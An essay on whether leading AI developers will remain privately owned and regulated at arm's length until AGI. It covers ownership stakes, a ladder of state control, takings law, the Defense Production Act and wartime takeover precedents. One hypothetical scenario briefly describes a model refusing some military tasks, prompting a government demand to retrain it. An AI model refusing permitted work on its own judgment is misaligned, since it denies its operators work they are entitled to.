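# Will Frontier AI Stay in Private Hands Under Arm's-Length Regulation Until AGI?

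## What the forecast says and which forecasts it competes with

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A few companies, most of them American, are trying to build one, and governments are working out how closely to supervise them. One forecast is that when AGI arrives, private investors will still own these companies and the companies' own managers will still run them. Under this forecast, governments will have rules on publishing safety plans, testing models and perhaps licensing them, and will also have influence as large customers and through their control of computer chips. Such supervision from outside the company is called arm's-length regulation. Its opposite is nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets, or takes over its management.

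### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The finished model consists of these weights, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it, which makes the weights worth stealing. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined foreign state without government help. That finding is one of the best arguments for officials who want a presence inside the companies.

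Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a crude measure of capability, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, so several laws use it as a trigger. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, said that models might be less than a year from improving themselves without human help, but that nobody had a clear definition of that point.

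AGI is similarly hard to define. Hastings-Woodhouse defines it as matching or exceeding people in every cognitive area, which is a much stricter standard than "most intellectual work", and a system might meet the looser standard well before the stricter one. The concept also has a political version, "credible AGI", which is a system that senior officials believe is AGI or will soon become it, whether or not they are right. Because officials act on what they believe, the state could intervene in a company that hasn't built AGI, or mistake a real AGI for an ordinary product launch.

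### The companies and their owners

"Private" here means outside state ownership, so it includes companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is controlled by a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which pledges to balance its shareholders' interests with the public good. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the group and employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. That left about 26% for the foundation. Microsoft's share had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to a regulatory filing reported in Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The Japanese group SoftBank had about 13% by November, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%*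 (2026). The foundation still controlled the group on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), published that day. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and the company has no plan to list them before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.

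Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders together have 50.1% of the votes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026). They hold these votes through a single special share. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds another single share that lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon and Google have large financial stakes, with 14.7% and 13.7% of the stock, but their class of shares carries no votes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

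The other large American developers are part of listed technology companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta builds its models in-house. xAI is part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which listed in June 2026. Microsoft trains its own models and also holds a share of OpenAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also private-sector companies, though they work under much closer government guidance.

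None of the large shareholders named here is a government. Anthropic's share structure also shows that ownership and control of a company can be largely separate. The founders' special share carries just over half the votes but no claim on profits, while Amazon's stake, worth more than $150 billion at the offer price, carries no votes. A state could likewise own a seventh of a developer and have no say in its decisions, or own a single share that gives it a great deal of control.

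### A claim that could turn out false

In testable form, the forecast is that on the day a system first meets a named definition of AGI, private owners will hold the leading developers, those companies will choose their own research and staff, and they will answer to government through general rules. A general rule applies to every company of a given kind, so an order to one company about one model doesn't count as one.

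Each part of the forecast can fail even if the others hold. Congress could buy out the shareholders. Officials could replace the executives but leave the shareholders in place. Or the owners and executives could stay while a government department tells them each month what to train.

The forecast would also be false if every company stayed private but a government laboratory reached AGI first, because the state would then be the leading developer. Mixed outcomes are harder to score. If Washington took over one company out of five, it would make sense to look first at the company that reached AGI first, and then at its nearest rivals. Heavy regulation does not count against the forecast, nor does a large defense contract that the company could have refused.

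The definition of AGI has to be set before anyone knows the result. Someone who chooses it afterwards can nearly always find a definition that private companies had met before the government intervened, or one that they had not yet met by then.

### A ladder of state control

The Cairo Review describes state control as a continuum, with formal seizure at the extreme. Seven levels of control cover most of what governments have done or proposed.

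Disclosure is the lowest. Biden's order required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government their plans, describe how they would reduce hazards, and share the results of tests in which experts tried to elicit dangerous behavior. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it never required any particular test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In testing, officials examine the model themselves. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for developers to give federal agencies 30 days' access to certain models before release.

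Licensing makes it unlawful to train or release a model without permission. No American developer faces such a requirement in December 2026, but one has asked for something close to it. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. He also proposed a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

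Directed production means that the state tells a company what to make and for whom. In the United States, the legal basis for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept contracts that national defense requires. Biden's disclosure order rested on the same act, so a measure's legal basis is a poor guide to its place on the ladder.

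The state can become a part-owner of a company by taking a minority stake, as the Trump administration has already done with the chipmaker Intel. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds.

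A government can put its own managers in charge of a company while private shareholders keep their shares. In September 2008, for example, a federal regulator took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives.

Government ownership is the strongest form of state control. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim offers the Tennessee Valley Authority as a model. This federal corporation grew out of a wartime dam and munitions works after Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for them.

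The table shows how much of the forecast survives on each rung.

| Rung | Private owners? | Own research and staff? | General rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if all comparable developers face it |
| Licensing | Yes | Mostly; a permit to train is some say over research | Yes, if the criteria are public |
| Directed production | Yes | Only while the orders are small | No |
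| Minority shareholding | Mostly | Depends on votes and vetoes | Doubtful |
| State managers | On paper | No | No |
| Ownership | No | No | No |

Disclosure and testing fit the forecast, and state managers and ownership refute it. The arguments are about the middle.

Licensing fits the forecast as stated, since a licensing authority can regulate companies entirely from outside, as drug regulators do. But an agency that grants permits at its own discretion, one model at a time, ends up negotiating research plans with each applicant, and the general rule could eventually turn into private instructions to each company.

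The rights attached to a shareholding matter more than its size. Kim describes two proposals. One would give citizens a share of AI profits through non-voting shares, which would not change who manages the companies. The other would give governments "golden shares" with a veto when public safety is at risk. A golden share might amount to a thousandth of the company and still let officials stop a training run, so it counts more against the forecast than Altman's 5% would if that stake had no votes.

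Directed production is the level of government control at which the common-sense test, who owns the company, is most misleading. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might use the Defense Production Act to reserve the necessary chips for a government project, which would amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else. The forecast would then be clearly false, even though shareholders would keep all their shares. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

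Suppose that in 2029 a company passes an agreed AGI test. Investors own it and its founders control the votes. Federal officials spend 30 days with each model before release, the defense department is the largest customer, much of the staff holds security clearances, and a statute lets the commerce secretary block a launch. Someone who cares about ownership would say the forecast came true, while someone who cares about who makes the decisions might accept all the same facts and say the state had effectively taken over the company. By the definition above, the forecast narrowly holds in this case, but it would stop holding once the defense department started choosing the research.

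### The rival forecasts

A centralized project is a single AGI effort under direct government control that replaces the competing companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the United States would end up with one. The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse works out how to make such a project safer and takes no position on whether it will happen. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for public ownership, arguing that oligarchs cannot be left in charge of a weapon of mass destruction. His demand is evidence about the odds only to the extent that it shows the idea has reached ordinary political commentary.

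In soft nationalization, the state gradually gains more control over private companies through many separate policies, without taking ownership of them. The term comes from the researchers Cheng and Katzke, who expect governments to achieve their goals this way and to treat outright takeover as a last resort.

The Cairo Review essay considers close partnership the most likely outcome in the United States. The companies would stay privately owned but come to resemble defense contractors, with classified work, security clearances, mandatory reporting, and priority for the government in a crisis. Agencies want the best models on secure systems, and the companies want government help with chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets. The essay also calls soft nationalization "already underway", so it evidently expects that process to end in partnership unless capability jumps suddenly.

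Of the three rival forecasts, the one that predicts a centralized project is easy to distinguish from this one. The other two also predict private ownership and differ from it only over how much the company still decides for itself, which is much harder to observe from outside. Government contracts may be secret, and informal requests from security officials don't appear in any statute. There is a real risk that in a few years people on all sides will look at the same companies and each claim to have been right.

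The Cairo Review describes a Chinese system of "state steering", in which Beijing guides private developers through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and administrative instructions. Under this system, Beijing has little reason to seize the developers because it can already direct them. If a Chinese company reached AGI first, the forecast could be right about private ownership but wrong about arm's-length regulation.

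In early December 2026 the United States is on the lower rungs. No federal statute requires a license to train or release a frontier model. Several states, including California and New York, have passed laws requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Federal testing before release is voluntary under the June order, which expressly rejects licensing. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits at the White House on 29 September. On 12 September Amodei had published the first of two essays calling for more oversight, and eleven weeks later, according to Ya Libnan, there were no new laws.

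## Why a state might not need to own the companies

Officials could get most of what they want from frontier AI without buying or seizing a company. This is the main reason to expect private ownership to last until AGI. The argument has four premises:

1. Governments want a few specific things from frontier AI. They want to keep the model weights safe from spies, deny the technology to rivals, supply it to their own armed forces and avoid a catastrophe.
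2. A government can get each of these through some measure that costs less than ownership.
3. Taking over a company is legally difficult and expensive, and it would probably drive away the staff who make the company valuable.
4. Governments choose the cheaper measure when it gives them enough of what they want.

If all four hold, governments will not take over the companies. Few people would dispute the list of what governments want. It is less certain that measures short of ownership would give it to them, or that frightened officials would take the time to compare the drawbacks of each option.

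### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke's argument for expecting soft nationalization was partly a response to Aschenbrenner's prediction of a single government project. They distinguish owning a company from controlling what it builds, who works there and who can buy the product. A government worried about national security needs that control but doesn't need the profits that come with ownership.

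Their list has thirteen sets of levers, covering management, operations, security and finance. Each set runs from ordinary regulation to something close to command. The table matches some of the levers to the four wants.

| What the government wants | A mild lever | A severe lever |
|---|---|---|
| Weights safe from theft | Mandatory security practices and outside audits | Security clearances and travel limits for key researchers |
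| Rivals without the technology | Identity checks on customers | A government agency as the only distributor |
| Military access | One-off contracts | A joint committee of officials and executives that manages the company |
| No catastrophe | Reports on large training runs | Government approval for each large run, or a ban |

Many of these have precedents in other American industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, for example, and banks have to check who their customers are.

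Cheng and Katzke treated total nationalization as a last resort, mainly because they thought some combination of levers would nearly always be enough. They also thought officials would see nationalization as a threat to innovation and to the American lead. They considered it impractical as well, because Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had tied their AI labs closely to the rest of their business. This was a prediction, and they endorsed none of the levers.

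One of their scenarios shows how far control could go. In 2029, American intelligence learns that China has built swarms of autonomous drones. Washington responds by requiring the AI companies to devote substantial resources to military work. It also puts officials on their boards, requires security clearances for key researchers and introduces permits for advanced chips. Private investors still own every company at the end, but the companies no longer choose their own research, and the officials on their boards can instruct individual companies. The forecast would therefore pass its ownership test but fail the other two.

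Cheng and Katzke's argument supports the forecast of private ownership but weakens the "arm's-length" half, because its four premises don't limit how much control a government takes. Regulation stays at arm's length only if the mild levers are enough, which looks doubtful for the security of model weights. If companies can't keep out a determined foreign state by themselves, as the RAND report cited earlier suggests, officials have a reason to be on site at the companies.

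The term "soft nationalization" can also be stretched too far. One early critic pointed out that most American industries face a lot of regulation without anyone calling them nationalized. The two researchers agreed that monitoring and oversight alone did not qualify. A new reporting law is therefore weak evidence of soft nationalization, while a government seat on a company's board would be strong evidence.

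### The price of a takeover

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which usually means the market price. For frontier AI companies, that price is now very high. Anthropic's value passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November, according to The Tech Portal. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, which made the 5% stake it suggested for the government worth about $42.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for all its work under the Defense Production Act in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That sum would have bought less than 4% of OpenAI at the March valuation.

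Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a way for the government to avoid paying compensation. It would take 50% of the stock of the major AI companies and call it a one-time tax, on the grounds that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Ilya Somin says this would still be a taking. Taking half of a house is a taking, and the Supreme Court once applied the Takings Clause to a small piece of a New York roof that the owner had to give up for a cable box. If calling it a tax were enough, he argues, a government could take anyone's house as a tax payable in land. Somin is a libertarian who also dislikes the plan as policy, but he cites two leading scholars of the clause who disagree about most other things and agree that it covers outright confiscation.

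The clause requires the government to pay for a takeover but doesn't forbid one. Congress could borrow the money. Lawyers would argue over which day's share price to use, since rumors of a takeover would push the price down beforehand. Buying Google DeepMind alone would be harder still, because its shares don't trade separately from Alphabet's.

A government can also avoid the clause by getting the owners to agree. Somin concedes that officials could use regulatory pressure or subsidies to make companies give up control, which he considers less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation but still open to challenge. The Trump administration bought Intel shares with the company's consent, using money that Congress appropriated in 2022 to encourage chip manufacturing, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*.

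The clause can also protect companies from regulation, not only from takeovers. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, warns that a rule forcing developers to publish trade secrets could itself violate the Constitution. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to stop a California law on disclosing training data. If a court read the clause broadly, light regulation would become harder too.

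### Who could order one

The leading case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman issued an executive order directing his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The shareholders kept their shares, and Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The companies sued, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure.

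Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- When Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events.
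- When the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its weakest, and it rests only on constitutional powers that Congress can't override.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had already passed statutes with their own procedures for taking property, and Truman had not followed them. One was Title II of the Defense Production Act, whose procedure the government's lawyers had dismissed as too slow. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Another of the statutes, the Selective Service Act of 1948, still allows seizure, but only of plants whose owners refuse certain military orders.

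A president who seized OpenAI by executive order would therefore have fewer statutes to rely on than Truman had. Government lawyers might argue that Congress has never addressed AI companies, which would put the order in the zone of twilight. The companies would reply that Congress deliberately gave up the general power to requisition property. They probably have the better argument, but a court hearing the case during a real emergency might be reluctant to rule for them.

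If Congress authorized the takeover, the president's power would be at its strongest under Justice Jackson's framework in *Youngstown*, and the main constitutional question left would be compensation. A takeover therefore depends on Congress, which can pass a law quickly when its members are frightened.

Seizing model weights would also be harder to reverse than seizing steel mills. When the government lost in 1952, it could return the mills. If officials held a company's model weights for eight weeks, they could copy them, and no court order could make the officials forget what they had learned. Even if the company won its case, it might lose much of what it had sued to protect.

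### The staff who could leave

The law protects the owners. A company's value also depends on its researchers, and no statute transfers them along with the shares. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, argues that this makes coercion self-defeating. Nobody has a reliable recipe for a frontier model, and much of the relevant knowledge is known only to a few people and isn't written down. Without non-compete agreements in California, they can change employers at will, and many are already rich enough to ignore a pay offer. They are also hard to replace with money alone. Meta hired leading researchers on packages worth tens of millions of dollars but still trailed the top American developers in early 2026.

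The essay describes an invented dispute between the defense department and an AI company. The department first demands an existing model without the contract's restrictions, and then the newest one. When the newest model refuses some military tasks, the department demands a version retrained not to refuse them. After a court fight, the company complies. Its staff work shorter hours and write more memos to protect themselves, and three or four senior people leave within a month. Investors notice, and the company struggles to raise money for the computing power it has already promised to buy. The government then guarantees the company's debts in exchange for board seats. By the end, officials control the company, but it is no longer at the frontier.

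This is only one insider's guess about how colleagues would behave, and patriotic researchers might respond differently in a war. But the damage in the scenario starts well before the government takes ownership. If jhallard is right, the risk of losing staff should discourage severe interventions as well as takeovers, so this argument supports the arm's-length half of the forecast more than any other part of the case does.

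The protection that companies get from depending on irreplaceable researchers may not last. jhallard acknowledges that every frontier developer is trying to automate its research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce. If it came to depend on 15 executives and a large automated research operation, the government could deal with it much as it deals with defense contractors. Officials who understood this might wait for that to happen. AGI, on most definitions, could do much of the researchers' work, so their leverage would be weakest when AGI arrives, which is when the forecast will be judged.

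### The economic case against state control

Adam Thierer makes a broader case against state control in a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He objects to both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. Cheng and Katzke use "soft" differently, to include many levers that involve no shares.

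Thierer's main argument is that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, so it helps to have many companies trying different ones with their own money. Once the government has a stake, officials have to decide which companies deserve support and which applications are acceptable. Companies then have more reason to please officials than customers, and newcomers find it harder to enter. Thierer thinks this would make the United States lose its lead over countries whose governments already direct their technology industries. He also fears that officials with influence over AI companies would use it to control what information people get from the models.

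Thierer's best evidence is the administration's recent use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. This is a clear case of a small shareholding producing a political decision. His historical example gives less support to the case for private companies under regulation. In the 1970s the economist Alfred Kahn ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline fares and routes, and concluded that the industry had captured it so thoroughly that the government should abolish it. Because private shareholders owned those airlines, the example counts against a powerful licensing agency at least as much as against nationalization. Thierer also objects to licensing. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable rules, which is close to the regime the forecast describes.

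Thierer may be right about the damage, but the argument helps predict what governments will do only if officials believe it, and they may not. Cheng and Katzke were counting on a general reluctance in Washington to interfere with private competition, but Thierer himself reports that the administration acquired direct stakes in a dozen companies within about a year.

### What emergency statutes already allow

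A president who accepted every argument against takeover would still have a lot of power over private companies. In June 2026, for example, the administration used an export-control order against Anthropic's models. The most important general source of such power is the Defense Production Act, which the Congressional Research Service divides into three parts. Title I covers government orders to companies, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand supply, and Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including one to arrange voluntary agreements among companies.

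In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), written after the defense secretary threatened to use the act against the company, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes several powers under Title I. The government can require a company to fill government orders before anyone else's, which agencies do routinely. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and it can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, officials used this allocation power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories, but they have hardly used it since. According to the Congressional Research Service, to control a material in the civilian market the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that there is no other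 way to meet defense needs without serious disruption.

The hardest question is whether the government can order a company to make something new. Some federal agencies think it can. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argued in work cited by Rozenshtein that if Congress had meant to allow this, it should have said so clearly. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

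For AI, the act's reach depends largely on whether an order demands a new product. If the government wanted an existing model without the company's usual restrictions on use, officials would call it the same product on different terms, and Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favors them. An order to retrain the model looks much more like a demand for a new product. It might also raise free-speech questions if a court regarded training as a form of editorial choice. So the act gives a president a fairly strong claim to use what a company has already built but a much weaker one to decide what it builds next, which on paper leaves the companies in charge of their own research.

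A threat may be enough. The act carries criminal penalties, and a company facing an order would probably have to comply first and sue afterwards. Rozenshtein suggests that the legal uncertainty is useful to officials, because they only have to make the threat credible. An executive might privately agree to terms that no court would have imposed, and outsiders might never learn of them.

The Defense Production Act grants no general power to requisition property, and Senator Jack Reed has noted that it doesn't mention taking equity, according to Lawfare. Even so, *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties have used under an ever-wider definition of national defense. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would limit the act's Title I to declared national emergencies,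 natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit might restrain a president less than it seems to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

Most of the act is also temporary. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved its expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the stopgap spending law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. If the final text kept the draft's extension, Title I will lapse on 11 December unless Congress renews it. The act also lapsed for several weeks in late 2025.

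The Defense Production Act's section on voluntary agreements is one of the few that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In June the president used that section to bring munitions makers together to plan production with the government, CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The government could try something similar with AI developers without requiring anyone to sell shares.

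## What governments did with earlier strategic technologies

The United States has taken over private industries more often than its reputation suggests, usually in wartime and usually briefly. It has also left some militarily important technologies in private hands for decades. Forecasters base a first estimate for a new case on how a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, turned out. The estimate depends heavily on which cases they choose. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, compared AI with aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography because each combined large commercial value with relevance to national security, but someone who starts from the atomic bomb will expect a different outcome.

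### Railroads, telephones and radio in the First World War

In 1917 the railroads employed two million people and made up about a twelfth of the American economy, according to Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*. EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act* recounts that by the end of that year, congestion had stranded coal and ships' fuel hundreds of miles from the coast, and there were rumors of a strike. President Wilson took over the railroads under a 1916 law that let him take control of transport in wartime. Federal control lasted from 28 December 1917 to 1 March 1920.

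According to Burns in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*, the government rented the railroads rather than buying them, and mostly kept the existing managers under a federal director general who had the final say. The U.S. Congress (1918) set the terms in the Federal Control Act. Each company could receive up to its average yearly operating income for the three years to June 1917, and the agreements had to provide for returning the property in about the same condition. Most owners thought the terms generous, and the legal challenge that many people expected never came.

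A government that rented OpenAI would not have to find $852 billion, which changes the earlier argument about the price of a takeover. It might even try to pay very little. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) noted in March that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was profitable, so a formula based on past income would give them almost nothing. The 1918 act let the president agree on a different sum where "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the formula plainly unfair, and AI companies would certainly ask for the same treatment.

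The telephone takeover shows how fast Congress can act. A member introduced the bill on 27 June 1918, the House passed it by 222 votes to 4, and Wilson signed it on 16 July. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how the bill's supporters presented it as a precaution and how Wilson gave assurances that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike. He used it six days after signing. Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who took charge of the network, had asked for government ownership in his annual reports for years, and the war gave him an opportunity to act.

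His department had nobody who could run a telephone system, so he told the companies' staff to carry on as before and took advice from AT&T's president. He also merged competing networks and raised rates, which angered state regulators. The companies got their networks back after exactly a year. The main complaint at the congressional hearings on the return was that the government could not control costs. Janson and Yoo conclude that state operation works best when the technology is stable and needs little new investment. Frontier AI, by contrast, is changing quickly and needs heavy investment.

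This is a good reason to expect that a government that took over an AI company would regret it and give the company back. It is a weaker reason to expect the government not to try, because officials in 1918 learned about the costs only after they had taken control. The forecast is about who runs the companies when AGI arrives, so even a one-year takeover would prove it wrong if AGI arrived during that year.

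Radio was the youngest of the three industries, and the Navy treated it the most harshly. The first radio factory had opened only in 1912. When war came, the Navy took over about 50 commercial stations and shut the rest, and in 1918 it bought patents and installations from two leading companies. Bills to make its control permanent failed. According to Hanna, the Navy then refused to return the industry to its previous owners because of their foreign connections, and passed it to RCA, a new private American company.

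### Technologies that began in government hands

Nuclear technology is the standard example of a state monopoly, but there was hardly any private industry to take over. The US Army had built the nuclear program during the Second World War, with private contractors running many of the plants. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the program to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which would own all fissile material and nearly all the facilities that made it. The act also made information about weapons and fissile material secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private scientist with no government contract. The bomb itself and the fear that other countries would get one prompted these controls.

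The government's monopoly on reactors lasted eight years. By 1954 the Soviet Union had its own bomb, so there was less to protect, and American companies wanted to build power stations. A new Atomic Energy Act let them own reactors under license, but the government owned the fuel until the 1960s and still owns the weapons.

The 1946 act's automatic secrecy is probably the part that would transfer most easily to AI. Congress could apply a similar rule to research on training methods while leaving AI companies privately owned. Researchers could no longer publish freely or change employers without legal risk, and officials would decide who could know what. The companies would have much less control over their own research and staff.

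The licensing half of the nuclear model also has supporters. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says developers might have to submit a structured argument that a training run is safe, as nuclear operators do for their plants. He also thinks the AI supply chain would be easier to police than the nuclear one. The goods on the international nuclear control list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

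Muscle Shoals, in Alabama, also began as a government project. The United States needed nitrates for explosives during the First World War, but German restrictions kept it from using the best production process. Kim explains that the country chose a substitute that needed huge amounts of electricity, so President Wilson ordered a dam and factories on the Tennessee River. The government kept them after the war and handed them to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933.

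The TVA's later takeover of a private power company is more relevant to AI companies than the dam. TEPCO, the largest private power company in Tennessee, sued to stop this new public competitor and lost in 1939. The TVA then bought most of its generating plants for about $78 million, Hanna writes, while cities and cooperatives bought its power lines. TEPCO stopped operating as a power company that August. The takeover happened in peacetime and without a seizure. It has also lasted far longer than any of the wartime takeovers, since the TVA still exists. But the reasons for it were regional poverty and the price of electricity, not national security.

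### Industries that stayed private under rules

Private shareholders owned AT&T throughout its time as a monopoly, including the year when the Post Office controlled its network. Regulators approved its rates, and in return it faced little competition. It also did a great deal of defense work, and from 1949 it ran Sandia, a nuclear-weapons laboratory, for the government. The armed forces had depended on the company for decades when an antitrust case threatened to break it up, and the Defense Department objected because it preferred to deal with a single national network. The breakup went ahead in 1984.

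Airlines were privately owned and closely supervised. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the R Street Institute's example of a captured regulator, controlled fares and routes for 40 years, until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. Safety certification, a separate system, remained, and aircraft still can't carry passengers without it. A government can therefore license a technology for safety without deciding who may compete, and the failure of economic licensing is weak evidence about whether safety licensing works.

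Encryption came closest to escaping control. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and in the 1990s its export rules limited software sold abroad to 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. According to Freethink's *Governing AGI*, companies did not want to maintain separate American and foreign versions, so the weak version became the worldwide default and Americans were less secure too. Officials also asked for "key escrow", in which a third party would hold a copy of each key for the authorities. By 2000 the government had largely given up on both policies because the software was already widespread and businesses needed it for online payments.

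Scientists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. They paused some experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions, which the National Institutes of Health turned into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, though companies generally followed them. Congress considered several bills but passed none. The agency relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. It probably helped that the armed forces were not competing for control of the technology, because President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons program in 1969.

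### What separates takeover from regulation

The table compares these cases on four features. Some entries are judgment calls, especially in the weapons column.

| Case | Private industry already? | Wartime? | Direct weapons use? | Civilian demand? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | Yes | Yes | No | High | Takeover for 26 months |
| Telephones, 1918 | Yes | Yes | No | High | Takeover for a year |
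| Radio, 1917 | Yes, but young | Yes | Military communications | Low | Takeover, then new private owners |
| Muscle Shoals, First World War | No | Yes | Yes, explosives | Later, for power and fertilizer | The state built it and kept it |
| Tennessee power, 1939 | Yes | No | No | High | Purchase by a public rival, lasting |
| Nuclear, 1946 | No | Just after | Yes | Not yet | State monopoly |
| Nuclear power, 1954 | Starting | No | Yes, through its materials | Expected | Private reactors under license |
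| AT&T, 1913–1984, except 1918–1919 | Yes | At times | Defense work | High | Regulated monopoly |
| Airlines, 1938–1978 | Yes | At times | Through aircraft | High | Control of routes and fares |
| Encryption, 1990s | Yes | No | A munition in law | High and rising | Export limits, later relaxed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | No | No | Possible | Expected | Research guidelines |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Yes | No general mobilization | Yes, and growing | High | Mostly disclosure and voluntary testing |

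Whether a technology was a weapon poorly predicts whether the government took it over. The government took over railroads and telephones, which were not weapons, while encryption was legally a munition and stayed private. Civilian demand is also a poor predictor, because nearly all of these technologies had it. It may still matter when that demand first appears, as it did for nuclear power between 1946 and 1954.

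Whether a private industry already existed is a better predictor, but mainly of the form state control took. The state kept nuclear technology and Muscle Shoals, which it had built itself. It can no longer do the same with frontier AI, because private companies built it. To own a leading developer, the government would have to take one from its current owners or build one that outcompetes the existing companies.

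Of the four, war best distinguishes the cases of takeover from the cases of regulation. The telephone network is the clearest comparison because it had the same technology and owners before, during and after the takeover. What had changed by the summer of 1918 was that the country was at war. But war isn't enough by itself, since the telephone network and the airlines stayed private throughout the Second World War.

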